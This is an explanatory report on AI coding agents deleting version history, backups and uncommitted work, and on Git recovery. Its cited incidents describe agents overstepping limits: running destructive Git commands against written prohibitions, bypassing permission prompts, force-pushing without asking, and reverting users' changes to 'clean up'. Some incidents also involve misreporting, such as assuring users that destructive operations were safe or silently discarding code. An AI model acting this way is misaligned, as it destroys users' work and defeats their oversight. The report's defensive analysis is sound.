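# AI agents that destroy version history and backups

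## What rollback depends on when an agent works on files and servers

AI coding agents are language models that edit files, run programs and administer servers on a user's behalf, often unsupervised for long stretches. This is tolerable partly because of rollback, which means returning files or a database to an earlier good state using version control, snapshots or backups. But an agent with enough access to do its work often has enough access to delete the history, snapshots or backups that rollback depends on. In one bug report, an agent repairing a broken repository renamed the directory containing the project's history to .git.bak as a precaution. After finishing the repair, it mistook the directory for a temporary leftover and deleted it. The working files were recovered, but the local history was lost.

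### The agent loop and the user's privileges

An agent here is a language model that carries out a task by issuing tool calls in a loop. The model only produces text, so a program around it, the harness, runs the tool calls and applies permission rules. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI are harnesses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files, describes the cycle. The user starts a session in a project directory and types a task, which the harness sends to the model. The model replies with a tool call, such as a request to read a file or run the tests. The harness may ask the user to approve the call, then runs it and returns the result to the model, which issues the next call. A session can last hundreds of rounds. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) uses "harness"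 similarly, for the layer that dispatches tools, enforces safety rules and saves state while the agent works.

Most harnesses have built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. The harness implements these itself, so it can check every call against a rule about paths. It has much less control over the shell tool, which accepts any command line, because the commands run programs that the harness didn't implement, and a harmless-looking script may delete a directory several steps down. Shell commands run with the user's privileges, so the operating system applies the same permission check to a deletion the model generated as to one the user typed. Unless a sandbox restricts the command, the agent can reach the user's other projects, the home directory and any writable backup disk that is plugged in. If the user keeps login credentials for a code host or a cloud provider in files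 on the same machine, the agent can also reach data on other machines.

Asking the user before every action would catch some mistakes, but it stalls the agent, and Zhong and colleagues found that many users end up approving everything or switching the prompts off ("YOLO mode"). Rollback is attractive because it lets the agent finish before the user checks the result and undoes what is bad.

### How Git stores a project

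Git is the usual way to roll back source code. Its documentation divides a project into three places. The working tree is the set of files currently on disk, which the user and the agent edit. The index, or staging area, is a file that lists what will go into the next commit. The Git directory, `.git`, holds the database of everything already committed. An edit exists only in the working tree until `git add` puts that version of the file into the index, and `git commit` then records the contents of the index permanently.

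The database consists of objects, which *Inside .git* (Evans, 2024) describes file by file. A blob holds the contents of one file. A tree is a directory listing that points to blobs and other trees. A commit is a small file with the ID of one tree, the ID of its parent commit (or parents), an author and a message. Each commit records the whole project at one moment, and the chain of parents is the history. Each object's ID is a hash, a 40-character string that Git computes from the object's contents. A file that has not changed between two commits therefore has the same ID, and Git stores it once.

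A Git branch is a tiny file containing one commit ID. When the user commits, Git writes the new commit's ID into that file. If somebody moves the branch back to an older commit, the newer commits stay in the database, but no branch leads to them. The user can find them again in the reflog, a local log of where each branch pointed. Each entry records the commit IDs before and after the change, who made it, the time and a short message.

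Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery* shows how commits can be recovered after a hard reset. In its example, a branch has five commits and the reset moves it back to the third, so the last two no longer appear in the ordinary log. The reflog still lists the ID of the fifth, and creating a new branch at that ID brings both back. The same repair works even if the reflog is deleted, because a consistency check, `git fsck --full`, lists the missing commit as "dangling", meaning that nothing points to it. Git's garbage collection limits how long recovery is possible by removing unreachable objects once they are a few months old, and Evans gives about 90 days as the usual life of a branch's reflog entries.

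This is why Git's introduction calls a committed snapshot very difficult to lose, though it adds that uncommitted changes can be lost, as in any version control system. The claim also covers only what Git's own commands do. The objects, branches and reflog all sit in .git, an ordinary directory that any process with write access can delete with one `rm -rf`. According to Git's *Plumbing and Porcelain*, copying .git elsewhere is enough to back up nearly everything in a repository. Deleting it therefore removes nearly everything, including the reflog and the dangling objects that the repairs above rely on. Git's hashes do not help, because they let Git detect an altered object but cannot restore a missing one. Zhong and colleagues count the risk of such deletion among the reasons why version control alone is not enough for agents. They add that Git never stored some of the files, because it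 tracks only selected files inside the repository, and the ones that users tell it to ignore are often sensitive or very large.

Git's own remedy is a remote, a second copy of the repository kept elsewhere, usually on a server such as GitHub, to which the user pushes commits and from which others fetch them. Cloning a repository copies its history along with the current files, so Git's *Distributed* page concludes that every user has in effect a full backup of the server, with no single point of failure "unless there is only a single copy of the repository". That exception often applies to one person working with an agent on a laptop. Even when there is a remote, it has only what somebody pushed. The message that a branch is "up to date with origin/main" is weak evidence of what the remote contains because, as Evans points out, Git compares the branch with a local note of the last commit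 it saw on the remote, and that note is often stale.

### Snapshots, replicas, backups and checkpoints

People use these four words loosely, and the differences decide what survives a deletion.

A snapshot records the state of a disk or filesystem at one moment, and is often kept on the same system as the data. (Git's documentation also calls each commit a snapshot, but here the word means only the disk or filesystem kind.) Some Linux filesystems, such as Btrfs, make snapshots part of everyday use. AkitaOnRails' *How Do I Protect Myself From My Agents Deleting My Stuff?* (2026) recommends them as the real safety net for people who let agents run without prompts, reasoning that a model running `rm -rf` in the wrong place is making the same mistake a person could make. Snapshots protect well against that accident if the directory was selected for snapshots beforehand. But a snapshot of a directory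 mixes the agent's changes with everyone else's, and rolling back a whole filesystem may discard the user's own unrelated work, as Zhong and colleagues note. A snapshot on the same disk as the data is also lost if the disk is lost.

A replica is a second live copy that copies changes from the first. It keeps a service running when a machine fails, but it is close to useless against a mistaken deletion because it copies the deletion too. Blum warns in *Solidifying The Cloud*, a set of slides on how Google backs up its data, that "corruption and deletes can replicate quite nicely". *SRE book notes*, a reader's summary of Google's book on running large services, adds that the bad change will probably reach every copy before anyone can isolate the problem.

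A backup is a separate copy of data kept for restoring it. Its lag behind the live data is deliberate, or at least useful. O'Reilly's *Engineering for Data Durability* attributes the value of backups to their logical and physical separation from the database, because an operator's error that ruins the database probably won't affect the backup.

A checkpoint is a state that the harness saves so that the user can return to it. Checkpoints vary a good deal between products. Bui's harness logs file operations so that they can be undone. On Replit, a hosted coding service, a checkpoint creates a Git commit, and a separate backup system copies the Git history after each commit by the agent. What a checkpoint protects depends on where the harness stores it and which changes it records.

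### Recovery point and recovery time

Restoring from even a perfect backup takes time and can lose recent work. Administrators measure the loss by the recovery point, which is the moment to which the data can be returned, and the delay by the recovery time, which is how long restoring takes. Organisations usually set targets for both. The *RPO* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the recovery point objective as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. The *Recovery Point Objective (RPO)* entry from VITA, the state of Virginia's IT agency, relates it to the time of the last backup and to the longest period of loss that the organisation can tolerate.

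Suppose a company backs up a 600-gigabyte database every night at 02:00, and an agent deletes it at 16:30. The newest good copy is fourteen and a half hours old, and whatever customers entered since then is lost. If the staff need half an hour to understand what happened and the backup restores at 200 gigabytes an hour, the database returns at 20:00, for a recovery time of three and a half hours. Hourly backups would reduce the loss to thirty minutes of data but would not change the recovery time.

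Suppose the agent overwrites a table with wrong values at 16:30 and nobody notices until 10:00 the next morning. The latest backup, made at 02:00, contains the wrong values. The last good backup was made 24 hours earlier, so it is now 32 hours old. If the company keeps backups for only 24 hours, that one expired eight hours ago. How long the company keeps backups therefore matters as much as how often it makes them, especially when an agent's mistake is hard to notice.

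If an agent ruins a source repository's working tree, the recovery point is the last commit if .git is intact, or the last push if .git is gone as well. According to Replit's documentation, its backups don't include uncommitted changes. An agent can rewrite dozens of files between two commits, so even a short interval may contain a lot of work.

### When rollback can stand in for supervision

Rollback can replace someone watching the agent only if a good copy of the data exists, the copy survives the agent's mistake, and the user can restore it. NIST's *Security Guidelines for Storage Infrastructure* likewise list data protection, isolation and restoration assurance as separate concerns. Rollback can only repair lost or altered data. If an agent leaks a password, restoring yesterday's files does not make the password secret again, and Zhong and colleagues argue that such access needs a gate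 beforehand.

Rollback requires a copy of the lost files, and it is easy to assume that one exists. In *Agent ran destructive delete script on dev vault without warning*, a user of the Cursor editor reported asking an agent to package a folder of notes for release. The agent wrote a script that emptied its output location before copying anything into it, and the default output location was the live folder. The agent then tried to repair the damage by cloning the repository again. The remote was intact, but it did not contain the user's personal files, because the user had told Git to ignore them and they had never been committed.

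Restores also fail more often than people plan for. A backup job can run every night and still write files that can't be loaded or that omit a recently added table. Blum's rule is "if you haven't restored, you haven't backed up". Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends testing restores against explicit criteria, including data integrity. For someone deciding whether to let an agent work on a database unsupervised, the date of the last successful test restore is probably better evidence than the backup schedule.

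Agents make it harder to ensure that backups survive. In this section, "shared failure" means that one action or credential can destroy both the data and the copy meant to restore it. Storage engineers have long guarded against accidental shared failures. An article in ACM Queue advises keeping copies in different failure domains, meaning places that no single foreseeable disaster can hit together. Neither a snapshot on the same disk as the data nor a .git.bak directory beside the project meets that standard.

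buildersitch, in *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, gives a clean example from inside Git. The author had told Claude Code to remove a file from the whole history of a repository that existed only locally. The agent made a backup branch first, which looks prudent. It then ran a history-rewriting command with `--force`, skipping the command's own safety check. The command rewrote every branch, the backup included, and ran garbage collection, which deleted the old commits for good. Git's storage model explains why the precaution was worth so little. A new branch is a new pointer, and it copies no content, so the "backup" and the original were the same objects in the same directory. A push to a remote beforehand would have left a copy that this command could not touch.

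If an agent holds a password or token that can delete both a database and its backups, a single mistaken script can remove both, even if they are stored in different buildings. This violates the usual assumption behind backups, that an operator's mistake stays in the system where the operator was working.

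## Git commands that discard uncommitted work

Git has several commands for discarding work: `git reset --hard`, `git restore` and its older form `git checkout --`, `git clean`, and `git stash drop`. AI agents sometimes run them on work the user wanted to keep. What the user can recover depends mostly on whether Git already had a copy. `git add`, `git commit` and `git stash` all make one, but saving a file in an editor does not.

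### What each command erases

`git reset --hard <commit>` moves the current branch to the given commit, then makes the index and the tracked files on disk match it. If the command names no commit, the branch stays where it is and the files return to HEAD, the commit currently checked out. Either way, the command discards uncommitted edits to tracked files, staged or not, and deletes new files that were staged but never committed. Untracked files usually survive, but Git deletes any that are in the way of a tracked file it has to write. Users can still use the reflog to recover commits that the branch leaves behind, and according to Git's manual page, the reset also saves the branch's old position as `ORIG_HEAD`.

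`git restore <file>` and `git checkout -- <file>` overwrite the file on disk with the version in the index, which is the last committed version unless the user has staged a newer one. `git restore .` does this to every tracked file in the current directory and below. Git keeps no record of the overwritten edits, and the reflog gets no entry because no branch moved. Staging a file therefore gives some protection, but `git checkout HEAD -- <file>` overwrites the staged version as well, and `git restore` can do the same with the `--staged` option. Codex's `/undo` command used that option until December 2025, when *Fix: /undo destructively interacts with git staging* (GalaxyDetective, 2025) removed it so that an undo would leave the user's staged changes alone.

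`git clean` deletes untracked files, and with `-d` it also deletes untracked directories. By default, it deletes nothing without `-f`. It spares ignored files unless the command includes `-x`, so an agent that uses `-x` can delete a local settings file or a folder of data along with the build output. Git never had a copy of most of these files. Running `git clean -n` first lists what the command would delete.

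`git stash` saves uncommitted changes as commits outside any branch and returns the files to HEAD. `git stash drop` removes one entry from the list of stashes, but it deletes only the pointer, and the commits stay in the database for a while. Running `git stash apply <ID>` with the ID of the dropped commit restores the changes. `git stash drop` prints that ID, so the agent's session log may contain it.

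By default, Git keeps a reflog entry for 90 days if its commit is still part of the branch's history and for 30 days if it isn't. Evans gives about 90 days, while *Git: avoid reset --hard, use reset --keep instead* gives 30, which is the limit that applies to commits dropped by a reset. A dropped stash has less time, because garbage collection may delete an object that nothing refers to once it is two weeks old. The age counts roughly from when Git wrote the object, so a stash that sat in the list for a month can disappear at the next collection after somebody drops it. Git starts collections by itself from time to time, which is a good reason to attempt the recovery before doing anything else in the repository.

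### A worked example

Suppose a developer has three unpushed commits on `main`, a new staged file called `report.py`, an unstaged edit to `config.yaml`, and an untracked file called `notes.txt`. An agent runs `git reset --hard origin/main` and then `git clean -fd`, a common way to make a project match the server.

| Item | After the reset | After the clean | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three unpushed commits | No branch leads to them | No change | `git branch rescue ORIG_HEAD`, or the commit ID from the reflog |
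| `report.py`, new and staged | Gone from disk, contents still in `.git` | No change | `git fsck --lost-found` returns the contents without the file name |
| Unstaged edit to `config.yaml` | Gone | No change | None in Git |
| `notes.txt`, untracked | Still on disk | Gone | None in Git |

The commits are the easiest to recover. The `rescue` branch restores all three, along with `config.yaml` as it was in the last one. If the agent has since run another reset, `ORIG_HEAD` may point somewhere else, in which case the developer needs the reflog.

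`report.py` takes more effort to recover. `git add` stored its contents as a blob, but Git records file names in trees, which it doesn't write until someone commits. `git fsck --lost-found` therefore writes the contents to a file named after the blob's ID, in a directory inside `.git`. The developer has to search that directory for a phrase they remember. If they staged the file several times, they'll find several versions.

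A hard reset mainly destroys uncommitted changes, which may be an afternoon's work and which Git can't restore. Local commits usually remain in the reflog. This helps explain many of the bug reports.

A copy of the lost work may survive in an editor's local history, a filesystem snapshot or the agent's conversation log. In *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, a complaint about Google's AI code editor, the agent ran `git checkout` to undo its own edits and destroyed the user's uncommitted work. It then offered to reinsert the code, claiming that its conversation log held exact diffs for the three source files. The claim is plausible whenever an agent has read the files or displayed a diff before running the command. Claude Code's rewind feature is less useful here, since Anthropic warns that it doesn't track files changed by shell commands.

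### Reported losses, checked against Git

The collection by Zhong and colleagues, which covers February 2024 to March 2026, gives one-line summaries of at least a dozen reports of agents discarding work with these commands. *Three Claude Code data-loss incidents from destructive git in fourteen days*, by yurukusa, lists three more between 25 April and 8 May 2026, from unrelated users on Windows and macOS.

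In Gemini CLI issue 22010, which is close to the worked example, the agent ran `git clean` and `git reset --hard` and deleted 11.5 hours of uncommitted architectural work. The reset would have removed the edits to existing files, and the clean would have removed the new files. Unless the user had staged some of the work, Git had no copy to restore, so the claim of permanent loss is credible.

In Claude Code issue 33850, the agent ran `git reset --hard origin/main` and destroyed two days of uncommitted work on Pulumi files, which describe cloud infrastructure as code. Git can't restore the lost edits to tracked files. Any new, untracked files may have survived, because a hard reset normally leaves them on disk and the summary doesn't mention `git clean`. In issue 7232, the agent used a hard reset and `git checkout`, and the user lost hours of development work. The agent had assured the user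 that the operations were safe, which was worse than a silent mistake because it removed the user's reason to save a copy first.

Other summaries probably overstate the loss. Claude Code issue 34746 describes a hard reset that destroyed three "untracked/staged" files. Since a hard reset usually leaves untracked files alone, these were most likely new files that someone had staged, and their contents should have been recoverable with `git fsck --lost-found` for about two weeks. Issue 34327 describes two hard resets at startup that destroyed uncommitted work and unpushed commits. The commits should have been in the reflog. In issue 22638, the agent ran `git stash drop` despite a written prohibition and, according to the summary, permanently deleted three days of stashed work. With Git's default settings, a recent stash would have remained recoverable for days after the drop.

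A case from Cursor's forum shows this kind of recovery. Razumovskiy (2026), in *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, reported that on 28 March 2026, two and a half hours into an agent session, all the uncommitted changes vanished from the working tree. The agent carried on editing the clean files without noticing. The title says that everything was lost, but the changes had gone into a stash. By the time Cursor's staff asked to see it, somebody had dropped that stash, and `git fsck` still found the commit, with changes to 45 files. (The `--no-reflogs` option in Razumovskiy's command is useful because `git fsck` otherwise doesn't list a commit that the reflog still mentions.)

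The forum thread also shows how hard it can be to establish what ran. The agent was only reading and searching files when the changes disappeared, and it had issued no terminal command. Cursor's staff said the cause appeared to be a bug in which an internal operation ran Git commands without asking. They also said that Cursor's checkpoints don't use Git. The reflog shows a reset one second after the stash, under the identity that Git uses for stashes. Both probably came from a single `git stash`, which does a hard reset after saving the changes. A reset in the reflog is therefore poor evidence that the agent chose to run one. In at least one widely discussed case, another tool on the user's machine was the cause.

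In Cursor's other forum case, *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, the agent ran `git restore` on a bibliography file, and the user lost several new entries. The user could not find them in Git's history or Cursor's, as one would expect for unstaged edits to a tracked file. Cursor staff called the behaviour a known issue.

*Cursor deleting critical files on remote pi by git commands* describes harm that Git could reverse. On 22 March 2026, an agent was trying to push to a repository on a remote machine, but outstanding changes there blocked the push. The agent connected to the machine and ran `git stash push -u`. The `-u` option adds untracked files to the stash and then removes them from disk. Those files included credentials that the live system needed. `git stash pop` would have restored them, but the running service couldn't use them while they were in the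 stash.

Sometimes none of these recovery methods works. In *Codex overwrote months of my local project work*, Codex replaced the user's local project with an outdated repository. The user then tried the reflog, the stash list, `git fsck`, the editor's history and a search of the disk, but found nothing. An ordinary reset doesn't remove months of committed work from the reflog, so either the user had never committed the work or the replacement had also removed the old `.git` directory.

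### Why agents run these commands

Agents often discard uncommitted work while trying to undo their own mistakes. In Gemini CLI issue 22649, the agent made unrequested changes, then ran `git checkout` and wiped all the uncommitted work in the project. In issue 18764, it overwrote large files with incomplete text, then made the loss worse by trying to repair them with `git checkout`. Git's latest copy of a file is the last one committed or staged, which may be hours older than the version the agent started from, so restoring it to undo a bad edit can also erase earlier work.

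Running `git restore` on a single file can still discard the user's work. Suppose the user has made unstaged changes to forty lines of a file, and the agent changes three more, then needs to undo that edit. Git doesn't record who made which uncommitted changes, so `git restore` on that file discards all forty-three. To undo only its own work, the agent would have to reverse the three-line edit or restore a copy that it saved before editing.

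Vague requests add to the problem, since "undo that" could mean the last edit, the last commit or the whole session. StudioMeyer, which runs an online academy for AI tools, briefly cites Claude Code issue 17190 as the worst case of a rollback request. It recommends telling the agent to ask which commit or file the user means. In *I asked it a git question, it ran `git reset --hard origin/main`*, the user had asked only for the right syntax to fix a colleague's Git problem. The agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor with automatic execution on, supplied a `git fetch` command and then ran the hard reset in the user's own project, erasing hours of work. Anthropic has since made Claude Code's auto mode block such commands when the user did not ask to discard local work.

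Agents also discard uncommitted work to tidy up. Before an agent proposes its changes in a pull request, it usually checks `git status`, which lists every modified file, including those the user was editing. In Codex issue 8213, the agent ran `git restore` on the user's unrelated changes to get a "clean" pull request. Issue 1736 collects similar complaints from several users whose manual edits Codex had reverted with `git reset`, `git checkout` or plain `rm`. *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* reports that the behaviour was repeatable, with Codex restoring whatever the user changed while it was working to the previous commit as "clean up".

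The lost bibliography entries also fit this pattern. The user had pasted the output of `git status` and told the agent not to commit certain files. The agent restored those files to their committed state, which erased the entries. Leaving the files alone would also have kept them out of the commit, because Git commits only staged changes and an agent can stage its own files by name.

Tidying becomes more dangerous when several agents share a directory, because they share one working tree and one index, and a hard reset by any of them affects everyone's uncommitted work. The two days of Pulumi files in issue 33850 disappeared from the main working directory while the user had several instances running. *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a report on a July 2026 Cursor build, describes subagents that overwrote each other's files and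 then cleared the local changes while trying to recover. The main agent then regenerated the lost work instead of stopping to tell the user. The report requests a separate write area for each subagent, and that subagents run in sequence where those areas might overlap.

### Safer forms and what they leave exposed

`git reset --keep` moves a branch as `--hard` does but keeps uncommitted changes in the working tree. In an example from the post on avoiding `--hard`, the user wants to undo the last commit, which changed one image, while an edit to another image is still uncommitted. `--hard` would discard that edit, but `--keep` moves the branch back and preserves it. If the reset would have to overwrite an edited file, Git stops with an error and changes nothing.

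In the worked example, `git reset --keep origin/main` would have preserved the edit to `config.yaml`, or stopped if any of the three commits had changed that file. It would also have left `report.py` on disk but unstaged it, so Git would have treated it as an untracked file. The `git clean -fd` that followed would then have deleted it along with `notes.txt`. `--keep` also can't replace `--hard` when the agent means to discard an edit, and an agent can always choose `--hard` instead.

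Frequent commits protect more, because Git can usually recover committed work but not uncommitted work. Cursor's staff recommended them in both forum threads. Aider, an open-source coding agent, makes them automatically. According to OpenOxide's *Undo and Redo*, Aider checks before each edit whether the files in the chat have uncommitted changes, commits those changes separately as the user's own, and commits again after its turn. If the agent's edit turns out badly, the user's forty lines are already in Git. These commits don't cover files outside the chat or anything the user types between turns. Ignored files also stay exposed. Someone who doesn't want dozens of small commits in the final history can make them on a temporary branch and combine them later.

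A worktree separates the agent from the user's files. It is an additional working directory attached to the same repository, with its own files, index and HEAD, so a hard reset there leaves the user's uncommitted edits alone. In the workflow Vaughan (2026) describes in *Error Recovery and Rollback Patterns for Codex CLI*, the user runs `git worktree add ../codex-workspace codex/task-42`, starts Codex in the new directory, and compares the branches from the main directory when the agent has finished. According to Vaughan, the Codex app creates a worktree for every thread, but the command-line version doesn't. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user tips* suggests running three to five sessions in parallel, each in its own worktree.

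Worktrees only partly protect uncommitted work. Git doesn't stop an agent from changing to the main directory and running the reset there. A new worktree also starts from a commit, so it lacks the user's uncommitted edits and ignored settings files, and a user who needs those may prefer to let the agent work in the main directory. A repository's worktrees also share its branches and stash list, so one agent can drop a stash that another agent or the user created. Clawdis' *docs(agents): forbid git stash without consent*, a rule file for a software project, tells agents not to create, apply or drop stashes without an explicit request, on the assumption that other agents may be working.

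Cleaning up worktrees is also risky. For rejected work, Vaughan's recipe ends with `git worktree remove` and `git branch -D`. The first command fails if the directory contains uncommitted changes, unless the agent adds `--force`. Together, the two commands also delete the reflogs for that worktree and branch, so a user who changes their mind has to recover the commits using the ID that `git branch -D` prints or search for them with `git fsck`. Deleting the directory by other means can do much more damage. In one Claude Code report in Zhong and colleagues' collection (issue 29249), an agent removing worktrees on Windows followed links in them to other parts of the disk and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

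## Rewriting or deleting a repository's history

A hard reset leaves commits in Git's database and their IDs in the reflog, so committed work usually survives. Other actions damage that record. A force-push replaces a branch's history on the server, `git filter-repo` can rewrite every branch and delete the old commits, and `rm -rf .git` removes the whole database, including the reflog. Recovery then depends on what other copies of the commits exist, such as in a colleague's clone, on the hosting service or in a filesystem snapshot.

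### Amending, rebasing and force-pushing

Because a commit's ID depends on its contents, Git can't change a commit in place. `git commit --amend` writes a new commit with the same parent as the old one and moves the branch to it. `git rebase` copies a series of commits onto a new starting point and moves the branch to the copies. The old commits stay in the local database, and the reflog lists them.

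If somebody has already pushed the old commits, the server's branch ends in a commit that the local branch no longer contains, so the server rejects an ordinary push. `git push --force` overrides the rejection and makes the server's branch match the local one, dropping any commits that the local branch lacks.

zeroasterisk, in *should always require user confirmation before git push --force*, reported a typical sequence in Gemini CLI. The agent committed a change to `main` and pushed it, and the user then pointed out a bug. The agent fixed the bug, folded the fix into the earlier commit with `--amend`, and force-pushed without explaining the consequences or asking. This lost nothing, because the new commit contained everything in the old one plus the fix. The complaint was that somebody else could have pushed in the meantime.

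If a colleague had pushed commit C on top of the original commit, A, before the agent force-pushed the amended commit, B, the server's `main` would end in B, without C. C couldn't be recovered from the agent's machine, because the agent never fetched it and the reflog there covers only what happened locally. The colleague's clone would still have C, and they could rebase it onto B and push again. But if the colleague had made C in GitHub's web editor, the only copy would be on the server.

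The user needs C's ID to retrieve it from the server. `git push --force` prints the branch's old and new commit IDs, so C's ID is probably in the agent's session log. GitHub also lists force-pushes in a pull request's timeline, with links to the earlier commits. The links work until GitHub deletes commits that nothing refers to, and users don't control when that happens.

A safer option, `--force-with-lease`, makes the push fail if the server's branch no longer matches Git's local record of it. In the example it would have stopped the agent, because the record showed A and the server had C. But if the editor runs `git fetch` in the background, the record changes to C even though nobody has merged C, and the push goes through. `--force-if-includes` prevents this by also requiring that the local branch has incorporated the fetched commits. buildersitch recommends using the two together.

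Zhong and colleagues summarise two similar reports about Claude Code. In issue 25472, the agent amended a commit and force-pushed it without permission, breaking rules in its memory file and bypassing the permission prompt. The original commit should have remained in the reflog on that machine. In issue 32476, the agent rebased another contributor's pull request branch and force-pushed it, against its instructions. A rebase normally carries every change over, so the contributor probably lost no code, but their clone no longer matched the server and their next push would have failed. The clone should still have had the original commits, so the contributor could have used it to restore the branch.

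Claude Code's auto mode now blocks `git commit --amend` on commits the agent did not make in the current session. That protects other people's commits but would allow the sequence zeroasterisk described, in which the agent amended its own commits.

A force-push is more alarming when the local branch is also wrong. In *Some things are never truly lost*, Saidi (2026) describes making this mistake by hand. Saidi meant to reset a development branch to its copy on GitHub, but reset it to `main` instead and force-pushed. Both the local branch and the GitHub copy now pointed at `main`, and two weeks of work seemed to be lost. Saidi had begun redoing it before asking Claude Code, which had a session open in the repository, whether it remembered the old history. Git still had the commits, so Claude Code didn't need to remember them.

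After a bad force-push, the best place to look for the lost commits is usually the repository where someone made them, since its reflog lists them. A fresh clone from the server would not include them. People often fix Git problems by deleting the local repository and cloning it again, but in this case that can destroy the only convenient copy of the commits.

### Deleting branches

`git branch -d` stops with an error if the branch appears to contain unmerged commits, and `git branch -D` deletes it anyway. Many teams squash a pull request into a single new commit when they merge it, which leaves the original commits outside `main`. An agent that tries to delete the branch afterwards gets the error even though the work is merged, and the obvious next step is to use `-D`. The same error appears for a branch with work that really is unmerged, so an agent that has learned to ignore it will eventually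 delete work that matters.

Deleting a branch removes its reflog but not its commits. Git keeps a separate reflog for HEAD, so if anyone worked on the branch in the same working directory, `git reflog` still lists the commits, by default for 30 days. Otherwise, the user can search for them with `git fsck` until garbage collection removes them, which may be after two weeks. If the agent also deleted the branch on the server, other people's clones keep a record of it until they fetch with pruning turned on, and anyone who still has that record can push the branch back. GitHub also has a button that restores the branch of a closed pull request.

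In Gemini CLI issue 20355, the agent deleted Git branches despite deny rules that should have stopped it. According to Zhong and colleagues, the rules never matched real commands because of a bug in how the harness built its patterns. In their summary, they mention lost branches but not lost commits, so the work was probably recoverable for at least a few days.

Carelessly deleting a branch doesn't by itself erase its commits. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to fix bugs without seeing the real fix, so the researchers removed the fix and all later commits from each repository. After they deleted the branches and tags, `git show` with the right ID still displayed the commit. They also had to run `git gc --prune=now`, which deletes unreferenced objects immediately, and then check that nothing remained. Twelve runs still failed the check, and the researchers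 cancelled them.

### Rewriting a whole repository with filter-repo

People use `git filter-repo` to remove a password or a huge file from every commit in a repository. The tool rewrites all branches by default, then clears the reflog and runs garbage collection, because otherwise the password would still be in Git's database. This removes Git's usual protections, so the old commits can't be recovered with the reflog or `git fsck`.

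As a safeguard, the tool stops with an error unless the repository looks like a fresh clone, because someone who has just made a clone still has the original. The `--force` option skips this check.

This is how buildersitch lost a project's history after asking for a rewrite, and the post blames "a series of operator errors" as well as the agent. The repository had about 32 commits, none of them pushed, and the loss happened in these steps:

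1. The agent created a branch called `backup/pre-history-rewrite` at the same commit as `main`.
2. It ran `git filter-repo --force`, with options to drop a document and a directory from the whole history and to run a script on every commit.
3. The command named no branch, so filter-repo processed them all. It wrote a new history of 7 commits and moved both `main` and the backup branch to the end of it.
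4. It then deleted the old commits, including about 25 that had no counterpart in the new history.

The agent noticed the loss when it counted the commits, and it reported this immediately. It said it had combined two filter-repo operations without checking how they would interact. The tests also failed because Go, the project's language, could no longer find the main module, which suggests that current files had disappeared along with the older versions.

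The agent had taken a precaution suited to a different command. A backup branch works well before an ordinary rebase or reset, because those commands move only the current branch. Before filter-repo, the user needs a copy outside the repository. `git bundle create ../before-rewrite.bundle --all` writes every branch and its commits into a single file, from which the user can later clone. buildersitch now recommends this, and also recommends limiting the rewrite to one branch with `--refs`. That option has the useful side effect of turning off filter-repo's clean-up, so the old commits stay in the database for a while. (Someone removing a password then has to delete them separately.)

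A copy on a server would also have survived, but only until somebody force-pushed the new history over it.

With no such copy, buildersitch used Claude Code's session logs, which record the agent's file reads, its edits and every shell command. A few hours of guided work recovered most of the files in full, but not their history. buildersitch then spent three days building a tool, claude-code-replay, that reruns the logged commands in order, including the Git commands. A language model selects which commands to repeat, because many of them combine a useful change with a step that would fail in an empty directory.

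buildersitch tested the tool three times on each of three projects whose history was intact, and eight of the nine runs reproduced the contents exactly. The commit IDs also matched when the author's name and time zone were the same. The ninth run failed because the logs were too long for the model to take in. But Claude Code had created all three projects from start to finish. The session log doesn't record edits that a user makes in an ordinary editor, so this method would recover only part of the work in most shared projects.

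### Deleting .git or a copy of it

When agents delete `.git`, they usually do so by mistake. In the reported cases, they took a backup for clutter, ran a command in the wrong directory, or gave a path that the shell interpreted differently than they intended.

In the `.git.bak` deletion described at the start of this report, the agent deleted a directory it had mistaken for clutter. In *agent deletes user's .git*, kingarrrt describes asking Gemini CLI to fix a broken submodule, a repository nested inside another. A submodule's `.git` is usually a small file that points into the parent repository, but this one was a full directory. The agent didn't recognise this as the cause and needed some prompting before it came up with a plan, which began with renaming the directory. After the deletion, the submodule's history was restored only because the machine used ZFS, a filesystem that supports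 snapshots.

Neither renaming `.git` nor creating buildersitch's backup branch had produced a second copy, and the new name for `.git` made the only copy look disposable. In both cases the agent seems to have treated the precaution as complete without checking that a second copy existed.

kingarrrt asked Google to forbid the agent from deleting backups of user data, such as files ending in `.bak` or `.old`, and to require confirmation before it deletes anything that it had not itself created as a temporary file. A rule about names would have caught this case, though an agent could just as easily pick a name like `git-old-config`. A rule about who created the file is harder to apply, because the agent did create the name `.git.bak` during the session, while the history inside was the user's.

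Running `rm -rf *` in a repository's root should leave its history intact, because by default the shell's asterisk skips names that begin with a dot, such as `.git`. In Claude Code issue 17410, which Zhong and colleagues collected, the user interrupted a command and the shell's current directory was no longer tracked correctly. The agent then ran `rm -rf *` in the project's root instead of a build folder. The `.git` folder should have survived, and `git restore .` would then have returned every tracked file.

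In issue 34514, the agent made a similar mistake with the sandbox disabled, running `rm -rf` from the repository's root instead of the build subdirectory. This time the command also deleted `.git`, including more than 76 unpushed commits. The agent then tried to rebuild the repository with a rebase and silently discarded all the code.

It is easy to lose code in a rebase, which replays the local commits on top of the server's version. If the two conflict and the agent resolves the conflict with the `--ours` option, Git keeps the server's version, whereas in an ordinary merge it would keep the local one. An agent that confuses these behaviors can discard the local code without seeing an error. It is unclear whether that happened here. If the agent had committed the surviving files before the rebase, the new repository's reflog should still have listed that commit.

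Paths cause trouble because the shell rewrites parts of a command before running it. Willison (2025), a developer who blogs about language models, quotes Claude's diagnosis of one case. The agent had run `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which names three project folders and the user's home directory, for which `~` is shorthand. Other examples in Zhong and colleagues' collection include an agent that tried to delete a file named `~` without escaping the name. On Windows, an `rmdir /s /q` command with broken quoting wiped more than 350 gigabytes from a D: drive, even though the user had turned on two of Cursor's deletion protections.

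Windows reserves the name `nul`, but Claude Code has created files with this name by using Unix-style commands, and ordinary tools can't delete them. When OpenCode, another harness, tried to remove an item named `nul` with `rmdir`, it deleted all the project folders on the drive.

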